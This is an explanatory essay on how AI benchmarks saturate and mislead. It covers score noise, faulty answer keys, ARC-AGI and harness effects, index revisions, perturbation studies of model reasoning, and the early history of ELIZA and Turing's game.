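Every row represents the same improvement in ability. The resulting gain in score is obvious in the top row, but in the bottom row it could easily be due to chance. The improvement in the bottom row still matters to users, since failures fall from 18 per thousand questions to 7.

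The curve is just as flat near zero, so a model can improve a lot before its score on a very hard test moves. If all the questions are about equally hard, steady progress looks like a sudden jump. Most real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the score rises over a wider range of ability and the test takes longer to saturate.

### Noise and wrong answer keys

The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 93% on 500 questions, that is 1.1 percentage points. If one model scores 92% and another 94%, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2 points about one time in five.

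A tester who has each model's individual answers can sometimes better judge whether a gap between two scores is due to luck. For example, two models' scores may differ by 10 questions. If the models disagree on only those 10 and the higher scorer is right on all of them, luck is a poor explanation, because 10 tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side only about once in 500 tries. If they disagree on 50 questions, with the higher scorer right on 30 and the other right on 20, luck is quite plausible.

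Mistakes in the answer key lower the highest score that correct answers can earn, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in the MMLU exam set contain errors. If every error made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect model would score about 93.5%. A higher score would then mean that some of a model's answers matched the key's mistakes.

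### How long benchmarks last

Benchmark designers have often had to replace their tests within two years. GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018, and a model passed its human baseline the following year. SuperGLUE, its harder successor, lasted slightly longer. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, lasted about four years.

| Benchmark | Released | Later result | Time between |
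|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | Above the human baseline, June 2019 | 14 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Above the human baseline, January 2021 | 20 months |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | 5 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Above 90%, by January 2025 | about 4 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 90.4%, by July 2026 | 16 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months |
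| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 99.9% in one test set-up, September 2026 | 5 months |

These lifetimes are only roughly comparable because the results in the third column aren't equivalent. The human baseline on GLUE, for example, was the average score of ordinary crowd workers, which was well short of perfect. Lifetimes also haven't shortened steadily, since GLUE lasted no longer than FrontierMath Tier 4. The bigger change is that a test now has to be harder to last a year. Crowd workers could answer GLUE's questions in moments, while the FrontierMath problems are difficult for professional mathematicians.

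*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites models' scores above 90% on MMLU as the reason for a harder test. The test has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written by specialists, and was intended to be the last academic exam of its kind. The best models scored below 10% at its launch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points on the test in a single year. By September 2026, 20 months after the launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis was calling it "a long-standing evaluation".

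Many of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam may be wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology answers and found about 29% incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question.

The organisers' selection method probably made this worse. They rejected questions that leading models could answer, and a question with a wrong answer key looks like one that models can't answer. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key, and models can solve 80% of the other 95. The filter removes 76 sound questions and leaves 19, plus all 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

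FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level math problems whose answers a program can check. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 97.6% on it in September, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

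The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would still have scored 58%. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, which is a better reason for caution.

### The three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each task has a different rule, so memorising old solutions should help little. Language models did badly until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% using a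 very large amount of computation.

ARC-AGI-2 (2025) kept the format but made the rules more complex. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams entered the 2025 public competition and the best scored 24%. The competition set strict limits on computing power that don't apply to commercial models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% in July 2026.

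ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying actions and watching what changes. It then has to plan how to reach the goal and revise the plan if something unexpected happens. The score depends on how the player's number of actions compares with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

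When ARC Prize (2026) launched the games on 25 March, it reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human score is 100% because people can solve every game, even if not everyone solves all of them. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

By November 2026, ARC Prize listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%.

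### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 on the day of its release. The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model in a test, including the prompts, tools, memory and retries.

A dispute about the harness had begun in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's leading model at the time, scored only 7.8%. They found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn.

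When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that fair comparisons need a standard set-up without any provider's special features.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested Astra both ways in September. The foundation's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores also used different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. At high effort, it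 scored 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with effort set to none, it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard result.

Astra could evidently work out the games, but it was less good at writing notes that could replace its lost reasoning. This is hardly a failure of robustness in the ordinary sense, since people would also struggle if they forgot their plans after every move. The Provider Adapter better shows how Astra works in OpenAI's own products, while the Standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

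Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the publication's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. Since ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, a later model's score near 100% doesn't on its own show an advance on Astra.

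### What happens when an index replaces its tests

A combined index has to drop saturated tests to stay useful, and this changes what its scores mean. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of currently nine benchmarks. It added the 2025 AIME mathematics competition in August 2025 and removed it in January 2026. That revision lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, although no model had got worse.

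Revising a benchmark can change how models compare, as GPT-6 Astra's scores show. On 3 September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 on version 4.1.1 of its benchmark, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2, which dropped the science test GPQA Diamond as saturated and added two harder tests of professional work. On that version, Astra led Sol by 4 points. Later that month, on version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 and Sol scored 47. All these scores used the models' maximum effort settings.

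In one month, the change of test lowered Astra's score by 8 points, gave it a 6-point lead over its predecessor and brought it level with Fable 5.1. By November, Astra's score on version 5 was about 57. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol and describes it as on par with Astra.

Replacing a saturated test can expose real differences between models. If two models score 93% and 94% on a test that makes up 10% of an index, their index scores differ by only 0.1 points as a result. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out complex jobs by typing commands, Astra scored 59.1% and Sol 39.9%. With the same weight, this test alone puts Astra 1.9 points ahead.

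But the publisher's choices also affect the result. Version 5 dropped GDPval-AA, a test of office work on which Astra had scored about 80 Elo points below Sol. It also halved the weight of GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents on which Astra had scored only 33.2%. Both changes probably helped Astra's score recover. Progress can therefore be measured only by comparing scores from the same version. Epoch AI tries to solve this problem with its Capabilities Index, which places many benchmarks on a common scale.

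Stricter marking can also leave more room for scores to improve. AutomationBench-AA tests models on office workflows and gives partial credit unless the model breaks a rule it was supposed to follow. Astra scored 68.5%, but the same run scores 41.6% if only fully completed workflows count.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Scores on a benchmark may saturate because models have acquired the ability it is named for, or because it tests something narrower. The Winograd Schema Challenge is a useful case because researchers have had years to examine how it saturated.

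The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test. It consists of pairs of pronoun puzzles. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The grammar is identical, so Levesque argued that a program would need common sense to get both right.

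The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge scored 58%. By 2019, models fine-tuned on similar sentences scored about 90% on the standard set of 273 Winograd schemas.

By then, Trichelair and colleagues had found that word associations gave away the answer in about 13.5% of the set. A program can work out who "they" are in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" just from how often "predators" appears near "lions". Sakaguchi and colleagues then built WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 problems that they filtered to remove such clues. The best model scored 79% on WinoGrande, while people scored 94%.

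Scoring the sentences in pairs is also more demanding, because a model that always chooses the trophy gets half the sentences right but no complete pairs. Elazar and colleagues used paired scoring in 2021 and found that earlier results had overstated models' common sense.

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concluded that machines had beaten the test without mastering common sense. That was a fair conclusion about the models of 2019. But later models did much better on WinoGrande too, with GPT-4 reaching 87.5% in 2023. Models passed the original test before they had much of the ability it was meant to measure, then gained more of that ability within a few years.

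### What each ARC-AGI version revealed about the last

Harder versions of ARC-AGI make a similar check possible. These are results that ARC Prize listed in October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | – |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
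| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Beam 1.0 solved about three-quarters of the first set of puzzles but fewer than a quarter of the second, which have more complex rules. Inkling 2 Small did well on both sets but almost completely failed the games. It was only 2 points behind Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-1 but 95 points behind on ARC-AGI-3. Inferring a rule from given examples is evidently easier for models than deciding what to try in order to discover one.

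Some of that gap could come from the harness, since the choice of harness changed Astra's score by more than 30 points. Low scores on a successor are also partly due to how it is designed, because researchers write a new test when models pass the old one, and they look for tasks that current models fail. WinoGrande's filter worked in much the same way. A low score on a successor can therefore show that the old score didn't cover some ability, but it exaggerates how much models lack overall.

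The leading models passed the puzzles and, within months, the games as well, which is evidence for the more favourable explanation. ARC Prize's recordings show that Astra wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation of its own, along with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. That looks like working out how an unfamiliar system behaves, although developers may also have trained their models on similar games, and outsiders can't tell how much any such training helped.

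### When predictions about a test fail

Experts have repeatedly overestimated how long tests would remain difficult for AI. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao said that some of FrontierMath's hardest early problems would probably remain unsolved by AI for several years. When ARC Prize published Astra's results, it also reported that it had expected models to need far more actions than a person, even when they could solve its games. Instead, in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

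Such sceptics were often right about the models of the day. In March 2026 the best models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. The sceptics' mistake was to assume that the weakness would last. It is more troubling to say that a test requires human-like reasoning and then decide, after a machine passes, that it never did. If every pass discredits the test, no result can count in the machine's favour. Critics of the Winograd challenge avoided this problem by finding specific clues in the sentences and testing models on sentences without them.

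ARC Prize also has a reasonable defence, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove *artificial general intelligence*, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Still, it described the games more modestly after Astra, emphasising that they have fixed rules and definite goals and lack the complexity of the real world. Its earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* said that the games made the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. Both descriptions can be true if real work requires exploration and planning as well as many other abilities.

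A perfect benchmark score doesn't show that a model is reliable in general. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but its larger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a hallucination rate of 59% in the tests of factual knowledge that Artificial Analysis ran the same month. That rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer.

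## Whether an ability survives a change in the task

A benchmark score shows how a model handles one set of questions, worded in one way. To test whether the model's ability is robust, researchers change a problem but keep the reasoning it requires the same. They call this a *perturbation*.

A tester can change the problem "Ana buys 3 pens at $2 each. How much does she spend?" without changing the method needed to solve it. Replacing Ana with Omar leaves the answer at $6, and replacing 3 with 7 makes it $14. The tester can also reorder the sentences, ask for a different answer format, or mention that the pens are blue. But adding a 10% discount gives the solver an extra step to get wrong, so a lower score after that change may only mean that the problem is harder.

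### What an average hides

Suppose a tester writes ten variants of each of 100 problems, and a model gets 90% of the 1,000 variants right. It may have solved every variant of 90 problems and none of the other 10. Or each variant may have had an independent 10% chance of failure. The chance of solving all ten variants of a problem is then 0.9^10, or 35%, so the model would fully solve only about 35 of the 100 problems. With independent mistakes, a model would have to get about 99% of variants right to solve all ten variants of 90% of the problems.

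A model with concentrated errors lacks something that ten of the problems require, and rewording them won't help. A model with scattered errors can solve every problem, but not reliably. A user who asked it three rewordings of a question and took the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time. Someone who asks only once can't tell which answers are wrong. Testers can distinguish the two cases by reporting the share of problems solved in every version as well as the average.

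### Changing names and numbers

The best-known perturbation test is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024). They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 problems, then tested 25 models on them, from small open ones to GPT-4o and o1-preview.

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was high compared with the scores on the new sets. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, a small open model. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some models had trained on the original problems. They also concluded, much more broadly, that current models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

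GSM-Symbolic bases part of its case on the spread in scores between problem sets. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15, although every set required the same reasoning. But chance alone can produce a spread like this, for a pupil as well as a model. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem and its errors are independent, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The observed spreads are smaller, which suggests that the errors were partly concentrated on particular problems.

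Later work also found a smaller drop in the average. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models. A problem that is hard with one set of numbers is usually hard with another, so fifty variants of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence. The analysis therefore gave each problem its own baseline difficulty before estimating the effect of the change. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models.

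They also found that the variants tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to match the ranges. They measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with 44 and 58 scores 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 scores 5.4, so each extra digit adds about 1. After they adjusted for number size, the difference was no longer statistically significant in half of the remaining cases, so some of the apparent weakness in reasoning was due to weak arithmetic.

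Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt by rewording the worked examples, adding headings for the given quantities, or asking for a short Python program. For five of the eight models, the difference was no longer significant under any of the four new prompts. If a general inability to reason had caused the difference, changing the prompt should not have removed it.

Their results don't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected. Each model's original score rests on only 100 questions, so a real drop of 3 or 4 points would be hard to detect in a single model. Many models' scores moved in the same direction, which is some evidence of a real drop, but it is weaker than it looks because all the models were tested on the same 100 original questions, which may have been a little easier. The 2024 scores support at most a modest effect of new names and numbers, concentrated in small models.

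*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that on GSM-Symbolic, having the model write a program for a computer to run was the method least robust to new names and numbers. This is probably because the model tested could already do the arithmetic reliably in words. Running a program should help when arithmetic is the main obstacle, but it doesn't correct the error when the model misreads the problem and writes code based on that misreading.

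### A fact that doesn't matter

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a larger effect when they added irrelevant information. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

All the models the researchers tested did worse on problems like this. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and even o1-preview's fell significantly. They then put eight variants of the same problem in the prompt, each with a correct solution and without the irrelevant remark. Most models still didn't recover, though a few that were weaker on the ordinary problems did much better.

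This is better evidence of a weakness than changing the numbers, because the drops were far too large to be noise. But the weakness is specific. Both models worked out that Sunday's total was 88 and added the three days correctly. Their mistake was treating the size of a kiwi as relevant to the count. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so the habit of using them all almost always works there. The habit is a problem for a user whose emails are full of irrelevant detail, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason about quantities.

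### From a failed variant to a missing ability

People often move from a result like this to the conclusion that a model never had the ability at all. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, set out the argument in steps:

1. If a model has an ability, it should perform robustly on any type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. There is a task of that type on which the model fails.
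3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

The model has been compared to a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would reasonably suspect that the student had cheated or had memorised reused questions.

The usual objection is to the first step, and it rests on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between *competence* and *performance*. Competence is the underlying ability, such as knowing the rules of a grammar, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Millière and Rathkopf applied this distinction to language models in 2024. As Grzankowski and colleagues summarise them, a capable model may fail because the test makes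 an extra demand, the model runs into a computational limit, or another process inside the network interferes.

Language models are known to have trouble counting letters. They receive text as tokens rather than letters, so this failure comes more from how the text is encoded than from an inability to count.

People also fail on variants of tasks they can do, so such a failure doesn't by itself show that an ability is missing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Early and small language models often gave the same answer. People also often judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them alone, and psychologists don't conclude from this that people can't reason about probability. Similarly, Go programs stronger than any professional have lost to opponents who played in strange ways.

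The trouble with this objection is that it can excuse anything. A defender who is free to blame the format after every failure will never have to admit that an ability is missing. Bayes' rule makes the disagreement easier to settle:

odds of having the ability after a failure = odds before × P(failure if it has the ability) / P(failure if it lacks it)

Suppose a model is as likely to have an ability as to lack it, and a model without the ability would fail the test 80% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 11% (odds of 1 to 8). If the answer format is so awkward that a capable model would fail 60% of the time, a failure lowers the probability only to 43% (odds of 3 to 4). The two sides disagree about how often a capable model would fail this particular test, and experiments can help estimate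 that rate.

The most direct experiment is to remove the suspected obstacle. If a model that failed with a strict answer format succeeds when it can answer freely, the format caused the failure. A tester can also check whether the model can handle the obstacle by itself, as McCoy and colleagues did when they confirmed that GPT-4 could spell the words in its puzzles. Another check is to make the same change in material the model can't have memorized. Chen and colleagues changed the names in code that was new to the models and found that unfamiliar names alone did little harm.

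By this standard, the kiwi result counts against the models of 2024. Eight solved examples should have made the problem familiar, but most of the models still used the irrelevant number. In Długosz and colleagues' study, five models recovered under every new prompt, which counts in their favor.

### Puzzles with too many moves

In June 2025, several of the same Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which set off a public argument over this question. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.

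Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens, although they were well below their token limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Critics replied that the test required very long answers because the models had to write out every move. The table assumes that each move takes 10 tokens and that the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time.

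| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

A model that is equally good at every move will therefore appear to collapse as the puzzle grows. With 15 disks, the answer would also exceed the 64,000 tokens that the researchers allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the models were already failing at around 10 disks, where the list of moves fits comfortably, so the token limit can't fully explain the failures.

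A second objection was that the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain rules, and a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across. Alex Lawsen made both objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude Opus. He later described the paper as a joke that got out of hand, but its point about the boat is correct. He also reported that models could write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. That is weak evidence, since the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

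*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests. Models handled solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time. Flaws in the tests therefore explain most of the river-crossing collapse but only part of the Tower of Hanoi collapse.

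Later that year, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues split a 20-disk puzzle into single moves, told the model the method, and had several copies of the model vote on each move. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. This shows that models can apply the rule as many times as necessary if the surrounding software keeps them on track. Someone who leaves a model to do a long job unsupervised depends on the model to keep itself on track, and the models of early 2025 fell short at this in the Apple experiment.

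### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people can be short because human misunderstandings are fairly predictable. Someone who can explain a concept and answer a few well-chosen questions about it usually understands it. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that such an exam is valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands things in the same ways people do. They use the term *potemkin*, after the sham villages of Russian legend, for a case where a model passes the exam but can't use the concept.

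Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, write its own, or edit a text so that it became an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

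The reported failure rates were 55% for recognising examples and 40% for each of the other two tasks. The 55% is scaled so that 100% means guessing. On a yes-or-no question, it corresponds to being wrong about 27% of the time, which is still a high error rate for a model that has just given the right definition.

Definitions are short and appear in many textbooks, so a model can learn one as text, much as it learns common phrasing. Applying a definition means checking a new case against each of its conditions. GPT-4o could state the rule for the poem and spot the violation, so its error is harder to explain as a missing concept. It looks more like a failure of performance, because the model didn't use what it knew while writing. Students who memorise definitions have the same trouble, so the contrast with people is probably less sharp than the argument requires. The models also date from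 2024 and early 2025, and only one of them was a reasoning model.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) compared a model's explanations with its results. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up programs by choosing among 12 hints to the compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions. At each step, the model named the cause of the slowness, chose a hint and saw the new measurements. In a second task, it adjusted the training settings of a small image-recognition network, choosing from 24 possible changes.

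| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that the measurements supported |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing compiler hints | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

In one program, the model predicted that its change would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got slightly faster, but the cache-miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the training task, the model correctly diagnosed that a new optimiser had made training unstable, but its fix increased the error on held-out images by about 50%.

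Chacón Sartori suggests that well-known rules of thumb work in the compiler task even when nobody can see why, while in the training task the problem is plain but has many possible fixes. This is plausible and matches most engineers' experience. The figures are shaky, though. The best speed-up in the cache example was only 1.3%. A separate run that varied how much history the model could see produced successful actions 20% to 33% of the time, compared with 72% in the main result. An explanation also counted as correct whenever the measurement it named moved as predicted, which can happen by coincidence. The study supports the modest claim that a clear, well-organised explanation from a 2025 model was poor evidence that its next action would work.

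### Judging grammar in 30 languages

The examples so far concern reasoning, but gaps can also appear between language skills. *M-GATE*, the multilingual benchmark with a private test set, tests whether models can translate English sentences into another language and back, and whether they can judge if sentences are grammatical. It covers 53 models and 30 languages, from German to Fijian. Scores on the two tasks correlate at only 0.56, so a model that translates well does not always judge grammar well.

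For the grammar task, professional linguists wrote sentences that turn on rules English doesn't have. One Finnish sentence uses *Thaimaaseen* for "to Thailand" where the standard form is *Thaimaahan*. Each language has 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences, and the model has to say whether there is a mistake. The score is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

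TP is the number of incorrect sentences the model flags, FN is the number it misses, TN is the number of correct sentences it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guesser has an MCC of 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, flagged 78% of the incorrect sentences and passed 58% of the correct ones. For 100 sentences, half of them incorrect, that means TP = 39, FN = 11, TN = 29 and FP = 21, which gives an MCC of about 0.37 and an accuracy of 68%. Its average MCC across languages was 0.36. The median model scored −0.02, and 29 of the 53 models scored at or below chance.

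The linguists chose these sentences because models got them wrong, which lowered the scores. They considered a sentence only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and then kept the hardest ones. If a model judges 95% of sentences correctly and a tester keeps only the other 5%, the model gets every remaining sentence wrong and scores −1. Several models scored below chance for this reason. On valid sentences that the linguists hadn't selected for difficulty, the models they checked scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.94, and GPT-5.5 from 0.18 to 0.90.

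The near-chance results therefore show that models share blind spots and that their mistakes lean towards accepting bad sentences, not that models which translate well can't judge grammar. On average, models flagged 44% of the incorrect sentences and wrongly flagged 46% of the correct ones. Native speakers often make many of the errors in the incorrect sentences, so a model that has learned how people write will tend to accept them. Whether that is a gap in formal competence depends on whether "the rules of a language" means the standard in grammar books or the patterns in actual use. A human baseline would help, since educated native speakers might miss many of the same errors, but the benchmark doesn't have one yet.

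The answer format also matters here. Models had to reply with one word, and letting them reason first usually helped. GPT-5.5 scored −0.07 without reasoning and 0.18 with extensive reasoning. But Mistral Small 4's score fell by 0.28 when it reasoned, even though reasoning improved its translations, so the one-word format can't explain every failure.

### Which failures remain in 2026

The best models can now handle most of the simple perturbations. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic used. Changes of format and wording had little effect on the stronger models. Earlier studies of grade-school problems had found large effects from such changes, including a drop of over 30% just from reordering the premises. Reasoning models such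 as R1 also no longer have trouble counting letters.

The same stronger models did badly when a question had no valid answer, especially when its premise was impossible. An example would be "A box holds 12 eggs and Mia takes 15 out of it. How many are left?" A sensible reply points out the contradiction, but a model trained on thousands of solvable problems may calculate something anyway. Right-or-wrong rewards, which encourage guessing, may make this worse. If models recovered once the prompt warned them that some questions were faulty, that would suggest the weakness is a habit rather than a missing ability. Users seldom give such a warning, because they usually don't know that their question is faulty.

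Language models in 2026 also made errors on counterintuitive probability problems and renamed code projects. Those results come from an average across models and from mostly small, cheap models, so the leading models may do much better.

Some models also give different answers when the task stays the same. *M-GATE* ran its grammar task three times at each model's normal settings. Within a language, a model's best and worst runs typically differed by 22 points of accuracy, about twice what sampling noise would produce. The sentences were unusually hard, so answers to ordinary questions should vary less. But when a question is near the limit of a model's ability, one correct answer is weak evidence that the model will get it right again.

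## Talking programs and game-playing programs since 1950

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each claiming to be the person, and has to decide which is which. A year later, Turing published the first program that could play a full game of chess, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. It existed only on paper, and Turing carried out its instructions by hand. People have treated both conversation and chess as signs of intelligence ever since, but programs improved at them in very different ways.

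In the original version of Turing's game, a man pretends to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's place. He also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction for the pass mark, but it is much easier to meet than Turing's original standard. The machine has to fool only 30% of interrogators, whereas an interrogator who can't tell the difference will be wrong half the time.

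### How ELIZA answered

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at MIT that replied to typed English. It followed a script, which was a list of keywords with rules for each. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum shows how the program answers "You are very helpful":

1. It looks up each word in its list of keywords and finds "you".
2. During the same scan, it swaps the pronoun, replacing "you" with "I". The sentence is now "I are very helpful".
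3. It tries the patterns listed under "you" until one fits. The first is "(anything) I remind you of (anything)", which doesn't. The second is "(anything) I are (anything)", which does. This pattern breaks the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
4. It puts the fourth part into a template, "What makes you think I am …", and prints "What makes you think I am very helpful".

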